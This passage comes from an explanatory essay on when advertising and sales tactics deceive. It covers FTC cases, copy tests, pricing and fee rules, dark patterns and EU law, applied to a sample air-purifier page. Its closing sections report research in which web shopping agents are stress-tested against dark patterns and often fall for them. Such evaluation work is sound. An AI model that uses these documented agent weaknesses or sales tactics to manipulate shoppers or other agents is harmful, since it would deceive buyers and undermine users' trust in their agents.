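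### Five ounces of milk

The standard example of the test is a case about Kraft's cheese advertising. In the early 1980s, Kraft was losing customers to imitation cheese slices, which cost less and contained hardly any milk. It responded by advertising that every slice of Kraft Singles was made from five ounces of milk. This was true, but processing removes about 30% of the milk's calcium. The Seventh Circuit's *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992) gives the loss as 60 milligrams, which implies that a slice had about 140 milligrams of calcium and five ounces of milk about 200. Most imitation slices contained roughly as much calcium as Kraft's.

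In the television version, a mother admits she thought of buying the cheaper slices for her daughter. She explains that "Kraft has five ounces per slice" and adds, "So her little bones get calcium they need to grow." Meanwhile, milk fills a glass to a five-ounce mark, and the glass becomes part of the label on a packet of Singles.

The FTC decided in 1991 that this advertisement made two false claims that no one in it had stated. The first was that a slice has as much calcium as five ounces of milk. The commissioners traced this claim to the word "has", the repetition of the exact amount, the picture of the glass, and the word "so", which tied the milk to the calcium. The second was that Kraft Singles have more calcium than imitation slices. This claim came from the comparison in the script and from a shot of a nearly empty glass shown while the mother talked about the imitations.

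Kraft had tried to correct the impression. It changed "has" to "is made from" in January 1986, and in March 1987 it added a caption with the right figure, 70%. The FTC thought neither change was enough. The caption appeared briefly in the middle of the commercial, next to another caption, while viewers were watching the pictures and listening to the mother. Viewers also had to work out a percentage of the calcium in a quantity of milk. The information was accurate and relevant, but few viewers would have taken it in.

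Kraft also argued that the error was immaterial. In one Kraft survey, only 1.7% of respondents said they would stop buying Singles if they knew about the lost calcium. The court gave more weight to another Kraft survey, in which 71% called calcium a very or extremely important reason for buying Singles, and to the rise in sales during the campaign even though Singles cost about 40% more than imitations. Kraft had a point, since people can care about calcium without caring about a 30% shortfall. But its own conduct weakened the argument. Kraft's advertising agency, a television network and a consumer group had all raised concerns about the claims, and an executive recommended keeping the wording because the business was growing "due in large part to the copy".

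### Real studies, selectively reported

The FTC's case against POM Wonderful shows how the test applies to scientific claims. The pomegranate juice company had spent more than $35 million on medical research, and its advertisements cited real studies. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) describes what the advertisements left out.

In one study, ten patients with narrowed arteries drank POM's pomegranate juice daily for a year, while nine others did not. A measure of plaque fell by up to 30% in the juice drinkers and rose by 9% in the others. Two larger studies, with 73 and 289 people, then compared the juice with a placebo and found no significant difference. Both larger studies were complete by 2006, but in 2008 and 2009 POM spent $1 million on a campaign that repeated the 30% figure without mentioning them.

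POM's claims about erectile dysfunction rested on a trial of 53 men that used two questionnaires. On the validated one, the p-value was 0.72, meaning that if the juice did nothing, a difference at least that large would turn up by chance almost three times in four. POM advertised the result from the other, a single unvalidated question, where the p-value was 0.058, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

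The court upheld the FTC's finding that POM's advertisements presented its juice as a scientifically established way to treat or prevent disease. POM argued in part that some of the advertisements called the research "preliminary", "initial" or "promising". The FTC replied that one or two adjectives don't change the net impression when everything around them is positive, and that "promising" is itself praise. It suggested that plainly stating that the evidence was inconclusive might have worked. A qualification probably has to contradict the false message directly, because readers will fit a milder one into what they already believe.

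### Accurate fine print

The FTC's policy statement warns that accurate text may not remedy a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. In one case, an expert witness estimated that a consumer would spend a few seconds at most on the advertisements.

Fine print can still correct a misleading claim. The manufacturer Litton advertised a survey of independent service technicians and disclosed in small type that the survey covered only agencies Litton had authorised. The FTC found this disclosure inadequate because it undermined the whole claim. But the agency accepted another small-type note, that the technicians serviced "Litton and one other brand", as a reasonable way to add a detail of limited relevance. In a case about a contest, the FTC decided that the body text corrected a possibly misleading headline, since nobody could enter without reading the text. A judgment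 about fine print should therefore consider how much it qualifies the claim and whether a buyer has to read it before acting.

A true disclosure can also come too late to prevent deception. Sellers of encyclopedias used to get into people's homes by pretending to carry out a survey. They revealed their purpose before anyone paid, but they may already have broken the law by then, because they had lied to get the chance to make a sales pitch. The FTC applies the same principle online. If an advertisement looks like a news story, it's too late to label it on the page that opens after a reader clicks. A refund doesn't cure deception either. In a case against Sears, the FTC pointed out that a money-back guarantee doesn't compensate buyers for the time and expense of returning a large item and finding a replacement.

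### When silence deceives

A true statement can mislead because it leaves out a fact. The FTC's guidance on food advertising treats this as one of two ways an omission can deceive. For example, a company could truthfully advertise that its crackers have a third less fat than Brand X when theirs contain two grams and Brand X's contain three. The fraction suggests a bigger difference than one gram, and giving both amounts would correct that impression.

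A seller can also mislead by saying nothing when people will draw a conclusion from the silence. Offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose. When a dealer asks close to list price for a late-model used car, some buyers will assume it was never used in a way that substantially reduces its value, so the dealer must tell them if it was.

The FTC once accused a business of deceiving customers in Alaska by selling unmarked craft goods, on the theory that buyers would assume Alaska Natives had made them by hand. It dropped the charge because it had no evidence that customers assumed this. An agent trained to look for omissions could also attribute a false belief to buyers without evidence, because imagining such a belief is much easier than knowing whether buyers actually have it.

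### Measuring what people understood

Officials judging an advertisement usually rely on their own opinion of what it means. Preston and Richards cite a count of 3,337 FTC cases between 1916 and 1973, in which 87.2% of the records showed no tangible evidence except the advertisements themselves. The alternative is a copy test, in which researchers show an advertisement to people from its audience and ask what they took it to mean.

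A good copy test also needs a control group, which sees a version of the advertisement without the suspect claim. Some people guess, some agree with whatever a researcher suggests, and some already held the false belief before seeing any advertisement. They will give wrong answers about the control version too, so subtracting the control group's error rate from the test group's gives an estimate of the share of people the claim misled.

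Suppose a researcher shows the purifier page to 200 shoppers and asks whether the machine would remove nearly all the particles from an ordinary bedroom. Ninety-two (46%) say it would. Another 200 shoppers see the page without line (b), and 36 (18%) give the same answer. Line (b) therefore misled 46 − 18 = 28% of shoppers. With groups of this size, sampling error is about 9 percentage points either way, so the true figure is probably between 19% and 37%.

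The result depends heavily on the choice of control. If both pages included a photograph of a child asleep in sparkling air, any false belief the photograph caused would cancel out, and the researcher would underestimate how misleading the page was. In the FTC's window test, using the version without "up to" as the control would have given a net figure near zero, even though about a quarter of the audience was wrong.

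In the Kraft case, survey results adjusted for the control group suggested that up to 50% of respondents took away the calcium message. The FTC gave the survey some weight but acknowledged that the closed questions might have encouraged people to say yes.

The advertising industry's flat allowance of 30% is also subtracted, so an advertisement that misled 40% of its audience would count as misleading only 10%. Preston and Richards add that misunderstanding a message is different from being deceived about a product. If a seller describes a green coat as blue, a customer who understands the description perfectly will be deceived.

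The 15% in the Firestone case came from a survey that the tyre company itself offered in its defence. The appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if the advertisement misled that many people, or even 10%. The larger shares in later cases, where the FTC found that an advertisement had conveyed a claim, include these:

- 17 to 25% thought that Anacin, a painkiller, was good for tension.
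- 17 to 38% took various implied messages from advertisements in a case against Thompson Medical, the maker of the pain-relief cream Aspercreme. Some of those advertisements included disclosures to the contrary.
- 42% expected to get the fuel economy that Ford advertised.

The FTC has decided that 2 to 4% of consumers was too small a share to count when that many took an ad to mean that a deodorant left no visible residue. The two commissioners who dissented from the 1983 policy thought that 20 or 25% was generally enough, and that a smaller share was enough if people could be physically injured or lose a lot of money.

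These percentages are only roughly comparable, because they depend on what people were asked. Researchers showed people a sweater labelled "Cashmora", with "No cashmere" in smaller print. When asked what they thought of it, 12% volunteered that it contained cashmere, compared with 22% when asked what it was made of.

### What people think of fine print

Copy tests measure whether people end up with a false belief. In *The Psychology of Misleadingness* (2025), Wilkinson-Ryan instead studied whether people regard an advertisement as misleading and whom they blame. A nationally representative sample of 1,501 Americans each read one of three stories about a customer who had responded to an advertisement with an asterisk. In one, a store advertised a $499 refrigerator that really cost $623. In another, an insurer promised "We Cover Everything!" but didn't cover broken windows. In the third, a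 bank charged $9 a month on a "No Fee" account because the customer's balance was under $500. Half of the participants saw small print beside the asterisk that stated the catch, while the others saw small print that only referred to terms and conditions.

| Advertisement | Small print | Advertisement is misleading | Customer is to blame | Customer agreed to the term | Law should ban the advertisement |
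|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | Specific | 90.5% | 49.2% | 51.6% | 84.1% |
| Refrigerator | Vague | 89.1% | 45.6% | 38.9% | 87.9% |
| Insurance | Specific | 50.0% | 69.8% | 86.6% | 56.3% |
| Insurance | Vague | 68.8% | 56.1% | 79.9% | 69.7% |
| Bank account | Specific | 76.7% | 59.2% | 78.8% | 73.3% |
| Bank account | Vague | 85.1% | 60.7% | 79.0% | 78.6% |

Specific small print clearly made the insurance advertisement seem less misleading. It had no such effect on the refrigerator advertisement, although it gave the exact price, and Wilkinson-Ryan suggests that people may regard prices as special. More than half of all participants thought the advertisement was misleading and also blamed the customer. They were much more willing to ban the advertisements than to help the person who had fallen for one. About three-quarters would have stopped the bank from advertising in this way,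 but only about a quarter would have let the customer cancel.

Participants in the study learned how each story ended before they judged the advertisement, so they had no chance to be misled, and the catch may have seemed more obvious to them than it would to a real customer. The results are therefore better evidence of whom people blame than of what an advertisement leads them to believe. They fit an earlier experiment of hers, in which 74% of people thought that a phone customer had consented to a price rise hidden deep in a contract, though the customer had neither read nor expected it. Yet Wilkinson-Ryan cites research finding that people read such terms only 0.2% of the time.

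This is a reason to be careful about asking ordinary people to label examples of deception. If annotators think a careless buyer deserves what she gets, that may influence whether they call the seller deceptive. It would be safer to ask them only what a buyer would believe after reading the page.

### Can a tribunal read anything into an advertisement?

The main criticism of the net-impression test is that someone who looks hard enough for an implied claim will find one. Kraft made this argument to the Seventh Circuit, saying that five commissioners, most with little experience of advertising, could not know what ordinary viewers would infer, and that they already knew from the complaint what to look for. It also predicted that companies would replace factual comparisons, which help buyers, with "feel good" advertisements that nobody could call false.

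Some evidence supports Kraft's side. In a second Kraft advertisement, which showed children posing for a class photograph, an administrative law judge found an implied claim of superiority over imitation slices, but the commissioners did not. According to the D.C. Circuit, the FTC's lawyers challenged 43 of POM's advertisements and other promotional materials. The judge who heard the evidence found misleading claims in 19, while a majority of the commissioners found them in 36. In the Mazola case, Owen reported that members of her own office had read the advertisements in several ways.

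In its *Pom Filing to DC Circuit Court re FTC case* (2015), POM Wonderful accused the FTC of taking a "paternalistic" view of whether truthful speech about research helps consumers. It then asked the Supreme Court whether judges should review afresh any finding that a truthful advertisement implies something misleading to a minority of its audience. Under the existing rule, judges mostly defer to the FTC, which regards interpreting advertisements as its "bread and butter".

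The usual reply is that a consumer survey, or copy test, can show that officials are wrong when they claim to see a message that consumers don't. Courts generally insist on such evidence when one company sues another over an implied claim. The Seventh Circuit declined to impose the same requirement on the FTC, reasoning that a survey is unnecessary when the implied claim is obvious from the advertisement. But it thought the policy case for making outside evidence the normal practice was "compelling", and it warned the agency against a "fishing expedition" for barely imaginable claims.

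Owen's sliding scale seems the best answer. The judge and the commissioners agreed about 19 of POM's advertisements, so the test does limit what people can find. The disputes are mostly about less obvious implications, where a tribunal's intuition is poor evidence. An agent will face the same problem, usually without a survey to consult, so it should be more hesitant about an implied claim when inferring that claim takes more steps.

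### The purifier page, for a human buyer

The express claim in line (b) is that the machine "removes 99.97% of particles". The line doesn't mention a test chamber, and people buy purifiers to clean rooms, so a reasonable shopper could easily infer that the figure applies to her bedroom. The headline about "the freshest air you will ever breathe" encourages that inference, much as the line about germs did on the Listerine label. Since the page has no qualification, there is nothing to weigh in the fourth step. The implied message is false, and it concerns what the product is for, so the FTC would presume that it is material. We don't know how many shoppers would read the line this way, but a copy test like the invented one above could settle that.

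A footnote reading "in a 1 m³ sealed chamber" would probably not clear the seller of deception. As with Kraft's caption, most people couldn't work out from it what they wanted to know. A figure for how well the machine cleans an average bedroom, printed next to the 99.97%, would do much more to keep buyers from being misled.

Line (e) is harder to judge. It expressly states a price of £120, and many shoppers will infer that this is the whole cost of the order. Clause 14 contradicts that inference on an important point, but almost nobody will read it, so on its own it is no better than the refrigerator store's asterisk. The ticked box is on the page itself, so the judgment depends largely on its label. If the label gives the price of the filters and how often the seller will charge for them, and it sits beside the payment button, a reasonable shopper has what she needs to form a true belief.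 If it reads "Keep my air fresh" and the charge appears only in clause 14, the net impression is false and the seller has deceived her. Even the clear version relies on some shoppers not bothering to untick the box, but that is an objection to pressure and inertia rather than to a false belief.

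## When does hard selling become deception?

Besides the ticked box in line (e), sellers use many other tactics that come close to deception, such as boasts, bargains, deadlines and persistence. For most of them, whether the tactic deceives depends on one or two facts, and an agent that knows which facts to look for can sometimes check them.

### Praise that nobody is supposed to believe

Puffery is exaggerated or vague praise, such as "the best coffee in town". US judges and regulators mostly allow it because they assume ordinary buyers don't take it as fact. The FTC wrote in its 1983 policy statement that it generally won't pursue such claims, or subjective claims about taste, feel, appearance and smell. It also tolerates opinions if consumers understand where they come from and how far to trust them. But an opinion can be deceptive if the speaker doesn't hold it, misstates their qualifications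 or grounds for it, or states it so that people reasonably take it as fact. A company that wrote "our engineers think this is the quietest purifier on the market" would deceive buyers if it employed no engineers, or if its engineers thought a competitor's purifier was quieter.

Other claims on the page can give a boast more weight. The company Jay Norris described a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" and defended the phrase as puffery. The FTC accepted that people use "miracle" loosely. But the company had also made grossly exaggerated claims about the antenna, and the FTC thought the phrase would make consumers more likely to believe the overall suggestion that the antenna was better than others.

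A US appeals court reasoned similarly in *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000). It held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was only an opinion on its own, but became a misleading statement of fact when Papa John's used it in advertisements that compared its sauce and dough with its competitors'. Pizza Hut still lost, because it hadn't shown that the slogan affected what anyone bought.

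An obvious objection to treating puffery specially is that companies pay for it. Ivan Preston, who co-wrote the review of FTC survey evidence discussed earlier, argued for decades that sellers would not keep puffing if it had no effect on buyers. The FTC's own policy statement gives his argument some support. It justifies its presumption about express claims by quoting the Supreme Court's reasoning that a business's willingness to promote something reflects a belief that consumers are interested. That reasoning also applies to puffery such as "the best coffee in town."

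Preston's argument shows that puffery probably sells things, but not that it deceives people. A slogan can make a brand familiar or pleasant without changing any belief about the product, as Coca-Cola's advertising seems to do. A copy test could separate the two effects by checking whether people who saw the boast rate the product higher on something measurable than a control group does. If they do, the boast has conveyed a factual claim and the puffery exemption shouldn't apply. An agent doesn't have to decide whether to ban the boast, as a court does, so it can simply give the boast no weight as evidence.

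Line (a), "the freshest air you will ever breathe", is puffery. No measurement could prove it true or false, and few shoppers would expect one to. "Fresher air than any other purifier under £150" would be different if readers took it to mean cleaner air, because a laboratory could test that. The agent shouldn't flag line (a), but it should still read the headline together with the 99.97% figure.

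### Invented bargains

Buyers judge what a product is worth partly by its former price, so an invented one misleads them about value even though they know what they will pay. The FTC's pricing guides allow a shop to advertise a former price if it openly offered the goods at that price, in good faith, for a reasonably substantial period in the recent course of business, even if it sold none at that price.

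The guides illustrate the rule with a shopkeeper who normally sells a pen for $7.50. He raises the price to $10 for a few days, expecting to sell hardly any, then cuts it again and advertises "Were $10, Now Only $7.50!" His statement is literally true, but the FTC treats the bargain as false. So if an agent found a single week at £240 in the purifier's price history, it would still need to know whether £240 was a serious price before clearing line (c).

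Under European law, a seller who announces a price reduction must generally state the lowest price it charged in the previous 30 days. A seller can evade this rule by raising the price for five weeks before announcing the reduction, but an agent can apply the rule to a price history without judging whether the seller acted in good faith.

The purifier has never sold at £240, and the seller never seriously offered it at that price, so line (c) is deceptive under either rule. The agent can't be certain of this from three months of price history, but even if the seller last charged £240 four months ago, that wouldn't satisfy the European rule and would be a weak defence under the American one. If the history covers this seller's own prices and has no gaps, the agent has good grounds for telling its principal that the saving isn't real. It can then compare £120 with what similar machines cost.

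### Deadlines and low stock

Dickinson describes a common trick in which a website learns what a shopper is looking for and announces a limited-time sale on that item, though the price is always the same. A fake countdown timer or stock counter adds to the pressure.

A real deadline is useful information, and a shopper who wants the sale price would be annoyed if her agent hid the deadline. Claiming that an offer will end when it won't is deceptive. EU law already prohibits traders from rushing buyers by falsely stating that an offer is available only for a very limited time. Such claims are not rare. For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Arunesh Mathur and colleagues searched about 11,000 shopping websites and found 1,818 dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users into choices they did not intend. On 183 of the sites, the designs were deceptive, and some used countdown timers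 that ran out without changing the offer.

An agent can check a countdown timer by reloading the page after it reaches zero, or by opening the page in a new session to see whether the timer restarts. Stock claims are harder to check because only the seller knows how many units are left. "Only 3 left" might also be true but misleading, if the seller has 500 units and releases them three at a time.

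The timer in line (d) sits next to the offer and restarts when it runs out. Most shoppers would take it to mean that the £120 price is about to end, which is false. One restart wouldn't prove much, since shops do extend sales, but a timer that restarts every time isn't tied to a real deadline. The verdict would change if the label read "order within 2 hours for delivery tomorrow", because an honest delivery timer also restarts every day. The agent therefore has to check what a timer is counting down to before judging it.

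### Fees that appear late

Online sellers often advertise a low price and add charges during checkout. This can be deceptive even though the buyer sees the true total before she pays, for the same reason that the encyclopedia seller's pretended survey is deceptive. The false price draws her in, and by the last screen she has spent time on the purchase and stopped looking elsewhere.

In April 2026 StubHub, a ticket resale company, agreed to pay $10 million over an FTC allegation that it had advertised ticket prices without clearly disclosing up front what buyers would pay, according to National Law Review's *FTC Announces StubHub Refunding $10MM in Fees to Consumers* (2026). An FTC rule now requires sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to show the total price, including every mandatory fee. The FTC also pursues misleading prices in ordinary shops. Gunn (2026), in *Family Dollar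 agrees to repay overcharged shoppers, offer discounts*, reports that Family Dollar, a discount chain, reached a $63 million settlement with the agency and 17 states in November.

Optional fees raise the further question of whether the buyer chose them. The FTC alleged that Hopper, a travel app that promised "no hidden fees", charged people for a "tip" and "VIP Support", charges it described as optional but had hidden and selected in advance. Hopper settled the case for $35 million in July 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Settles with Hopper Over Hidden Fee Practices*, the agency called the buried charges unfair and separately accused Hopper of misrepresenting the benefits of VIP Support and another product. The distinction is useful for an agent because charging someone without consent is wrong even if nobody made a false statement about the charge.

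An agent can catch most fees that appear late in checkout by going as far as the payment screen for each candidate and comparing totals. It should also check the basket for items the site has added.

### Fake and paid reviews

An accurate review can still mislead if its author has something to gain, because readers trust it on the assumption that the author doesn't. Dickinson notes that the FTC requires influencers to disclose any "material connection" with a brand, including payment and free products. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has also banned sellers from buying reviews on condition that they are positive, and from creating or buying reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product.

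A seller may give away a purifier and ask for an honest review, provided the reviewer discloses the gift. It becomes deception if the seller pays only for five-star reviews or keeps the gift secret. An agent can rarely tell whether a seller has done either. Forty glowing reviews posted on the same afternoon would be grounds for ignoring the average score, but they wouldn't prove who wrote them. A product that has just appeared on television might receive the same burst.

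### Pressure without a falsehood

Some hard selling makes no claim that could be false. Dickinson mentions websites where a customer can decline an offer only by clicking "No Thanks, I Don't Like Saving Money". Nobody believes that the button reveals the customer's attitude to money. If it works, it does so by making her feel foolish. A pop-up that returns every two minutes can also pressure her without making any claim about the product.

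Only some emotional appeals are deceptive. A photograph of a coughing child beside an air purifier plays on a parent's worry, but if that worry is justified, the picture points to a real reason to buy. It becomes deceptive if it implies something untrue, such as that ordinary bedroom air makes healthy children ill. The agent can therefore treat the picture like any other implied claim, by asking what a parent would conclude from it and whether that conclusion is true.

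Sellers who obstruct cancellation sometimes deceive as well. In July 2026 the FTC filed a complaint against Genesis Tech, a network of apps. PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026) describes a $1.99 charge that turned into $45 a month and a cancel button that didn't work. Such a button is deceptive because people expect a button marked "cancel" to cancel the subscription. A button that works only after nine screens of special offers is tiring but not deceptive, unless the seller had promised that leaving would be easy.

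US law has three ways of dealing with such practices. The FTC can call a practice deceptive if it misleads people. It can call a practice unfair, without showing that anyone was misled, if the practice is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. For online subscriptions, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC sued Amazon under that act over Prime, and Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in 2025.

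The FTC tried to go further in 2024 with a "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required leaving a subscription to be at least as easy as joining it. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025 on procedural grounds, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that Congress requires, as Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* explains. In March 2026 the FTC began seeking public comments on a possible replacement. New York City has adopted its own version, according to Bode's *click to cancel* (2026).

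### Europe's separate category

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 separates misleading practices (Articles 6 and 7) from aggressive ones (Articles 8 and 9), and Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* applies this division to dark patterns. A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, and so leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. Judges consider, among other things, how persistent the trader was, whether it exploited a misfortune, and whether it put burdensome obstacles to ending a contract. The nine screens of special offers could qualify as aggressive even if they contain no false statements.

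Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, a later EU law, is worded more broadly. It prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. But it doesn't apply to an ordinary shop's own website, and it excludes practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers.

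On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) to close that gap. The act would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would keep the existing rules on misleading and aggressive practices. A new Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. The Commission would be able to fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some cross-border breaches.

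The proposal also lists designs that would be unlawful in all circumstances. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, cites a count of ten, including false low-stock claims, nagging pop-ups and pre-ticked add-ons. The filter subscription in line (e) would presumably break the ban on pre-ticked add-ons even if its label were clear.

None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. It is also unclear how the text would apply when software does the shopping. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists AI agents among the subjects that still need careful thought.

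### Do bans on manipulation reach honest persuasion?

Dickinson objects to the words "manipulation" and "impairment" in Article 25, but not to its ban on deception, which he thinks merely repeats old law. He thinks the two words also cover truthful but especially persuasive offers that regulators believe consumers would be better off declining. He compares bans on such offers with usury laws, which cap interest rates to protect borrowers and, according to their critics, leave people with poor credit histories unable to borrow. He also expects companies to experiment less with new designs if they can't tell which ones are lawful.

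The opposing case starts from the company's control over the interface. The DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) asks lawmakers to recognise a structural "digital asymmetry" between companies and their users. On this view, checking individual sentences for falsehoods is a mistake when the whole environment favours the seller. The brief proposes banning design that subjects users to a provider's commercial interests at the expense of their autonomy, which it describes as treating the root cause instead of isolated symptoms.

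Dickinson is right that the general wording is vague. A truthful countdown to the end of a genuine sale still puts pressure on people, and a shop can't easily tell whether a regulator would call it manipulative. The Observatory's test has the same weakness, because nearly all selling serves the seller's interests and somebody has to decide when it undermines the buyer's autonomy. But the objection applies much less to obstructed cancellation. A customer who is trying to cancel has already decided to leave, and making her click through nine screens gives her no new reason to stay. A list of specific banned designs also removes much of the vagueness, although the Commission could add to the list without new legislation.

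An agent can respond to pressure tactics more freely than a regulator can, because ignoring a guilt trip doesn't stop the seller from using it on everyone else or remove truthful information from the market. But the agent should report what it found accurately. For example, it should warn the user that a site makes cancelling difficult rather than call the site deceptive, which may be unfounded.

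### Bluffing and convention

The professional rules for US lawyers allow bluffing in much the same way as Carson's account of hardened negotiators. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. The official comment on the rule adds that, under the accepted conventions of negotiation, people ordinarily don't take certain statements as statements of material fact, including estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement. A lawyer whose client would pay $100,000 can therefore usually say that the client doesn't intend to go above $80,000.

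The exemption doesn't extend to other facts. In a 2006 formal opinion, the association described an employer's lawyer who tells a union that a new benefit would cost $100 per employee, knowing that it would cost $20. That is a false statement of material fact, even though it serves the same purpose as a bluff about the client's limit. Courts have drawn a similar line outside the legal profession. In 1952 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had raised the rent by inventing a higher offer from someone else.

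The exemption rests on a shared convention, so it may fail where only one side knows the convention. A shopper who asks a store's chat assistant for a discount and reads "this is the lowest price we can offer" may well believe it, particularly if the store's prices are usually fixed. An agent should look for signs that haggling is normal there, such as a seller who invites offers or has already moved from an earlier "final" price.

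Suppose the purifier's seller does invite offers, and the agent offers £100. If the seller replies that £115 is its absolute limit, the agent can treat this as haggling and offer £105. If the seller replies that another customer has just offered £118 for the last one in stock, it has made two factual claims. The agent should not raise its offer because of either claim unless it has some reason to believe it.

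## Which sales tactics mislead AI agents?

To test whether an agent falls for a sales tactic, researchers give it a shopping task on a website that uses the tactic and record what it does. These experiments mostly count clicks and purchases, whereas a copy test asks people what they believe. An agent that pays for an unwanted warranty may have thought it was compulsory or may not have noticed it. A high failure rate therefore shows that a tactic works on agents, but not necessarily that it deceives them.

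The tested models are also out of date. The newest one in the four main tests of dark patterns is GPT-5.1, from November 2025. Agents in use in December 2026 may resist some of these tactics better, so the differences between tactics are probably more useful than the exact rates.

### Agents against dark patterns

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) gave agents 700 tasks, such as buying a bouquet for less than $30. They generated websites for 600 of the tasks and used saved copies of real websites for the other 100. Each site contained a dark pattern that the agent could avoid, such as preselected premium shipping. Six agents, running on models that included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, fell for the dark pattern in 60 to 79% of attempts on the generated sites and 55 to 71% on the copies. Two hundred people who weren't told about the dark patterns fell for 31%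 of them on the generated sites and 33% on the copies. Every agent completed almost all of the tasks on versions of the generated sites without dark patterns, so the tasks themselves weren't too hard.

In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found no such gap between people and agents. They wrote 313 tasks for 55 live websites, including Amazon, Booking.com and Starbucks, and used a browser extension to insert dark patterns into the pages. The dark patterns were realistic enough that 25 of the 29 human participants thought they came from the websites. People avoided 67.5% of them, and the five agents avoided between 62% and 68%. The participants were young and well educated, and they shopped online every week. Other research has found that older and less educated people are more susceptible to dark patterns, so the average shopper might do worse than both these participants and the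 agents.

People fell for roughly a third of the dark patterns in both DECEPTICON and SusBench. The results for agents differed between the studies, even when the agents ran on the same model. Agents running on GPT-5 fell for 71% of the dark patterns on the generated sites in DECEPTICON and 32% of those in SusBench.

Some of this difference may come from how Cuvin and colleagues made their websites. After an AI model generated a dark pattern, an agent attempted the task, and the software used the result to make the dark pattern harder to avoid. They ran only one round of this, but it could still have fitted the dark patterns to agents' weaknesses more than to people's. This can't explain the whole difference, because agents did nearly as badly on the copies of real websites.

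The tasks may matter more. Fake social proof, meaning invented signs of popularity such as false testimonials, worked on agents 60 to 94% of the time in DECEPTICON but only 6 or 7% of the time in SusBench. In the example SusBench gives, the fake message promotes a free trial that the user never asked for, and the agent can decline it. DECEPTICON includes tasks such as buying "the best" air fryer, where popularity looks like relevant evidence. An agent could sensibly ignore a popular offer unrelated to its task and still use popularity to choose between products. A shopper looking for a good air purifier has given her agent a task like the air fryer one, so the higher figures may be the better guide to what would happen to her.

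*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that agents differ widely in how often they fall for dark patterns, even when they use the same model. The researchers built TrickyArena, a set of four websites (a shop, a streaming service, a news site and a health portal). They ran six agents on GPT-4o through 88 scenarios with one dark pattern each, three times per scenario. The agents fell for the dark pattern 41% of the time on average, but the rate was 12% for Agent-E and 72% for Skyvern. The researchers didn't test people.

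Since the model was the same, the difference must come mostly from the software around it, which determines which parts of a page the model receives and what it can click. On the Starbucks website, Guo and colleagues inserted an advertisement that looked like a checkout button, with the word "Advertisement" in small type above it. One kind of agent picks out the clickable elements from the page's code. Its software drew a box around the button but not the label, and the model apparently took the button for the real one. With Gemini or Claude as the model, this kind of agent fell for more than half of all disguised advertisements. Agents that used only screenshots fell for 16% of them. But the agents that used the page's code did better with pop-ups, because the code revealed close buttons that were hard to see in a screenshot.

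Dark patterns can also reinforce one another. An agent in TrickyArena ignored an advertisement asking for political donations when the news site had no other dark patterns. When the researchers added three windows that obstructed the page, the agent clicked "donate now". It seems to have been clicking on things behind the windows without a clear plan. Real shopping sites often use several dark patterns at once, so testing them one at a time may understate how often agents fail.

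### Does stronger reasoning help?

Cuvin and colleagues found that dark patterns misled more capable models more often in two of three comparisons. Among four sizes of Qwen-2.5-VL, the smallest, with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), fell for 38.5% of the dark patterns, and the largest, with 72 billion, fell for 73.7%. When the researchers raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens (word fragments), its failure rate rose from 37.6% to 71.2%. More reasoning made no clear difference for OpenAI's o3.

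Gemini's written reasoning shows how one failure happened. The task was to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up announced that Air Fryer B would soon be "Gone Forever!" With little time to reason, Gemini dismissed this as "classic marketing", closed the window and later chose a different air fryer. With more time, it also closed the window, but later reconsidered the message in its reasoning, considered whether it was "a clue that it's a worthwhile product", and bought Air Fryer B.

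However, a weak agent can avoid a dark pattern by failing its task before the pattern can affect it. The smallest Qwen model completed 11.7% of its tasks and fell for the dark pattern in 38.5% of attempts, so in at least about half of its attempts it did neither. The largest model completed 38.6% of its tasks, more than three times the smallest model's rate, while it fell for the dark pattern about twice as often. Ersoy and colleagues found direct evidence for this explanation. The agents that were best at their tasks were also the most likely to fall for a dark pattern. They also watched 50 recordings in which weaker agents avoided the dark pattern but failed the task, and in most of them the agent got stuck or never reached the dark pattern.

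This explains less of the result for Gemini, whose success rate rose by only about 10 percentage points as it reasoned for longer. The air fryer case also suggests that long reasoning can itself do some harm by giving the model more chances to treat a sales message as evidence.

In other comparisons, stronger models did better. In the same experiment and with the same software, GPT-5 fell for fewer dark patterns than the older GPT-4o, though the difference was only 8 points. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents on platforms with their own interests, reports that larger models were more faithful to their users. A more capable agent probably gets further into a website and so meets more tricks, but is also better at recognising some of them. Which effect is larger seems to depend on the tactic.

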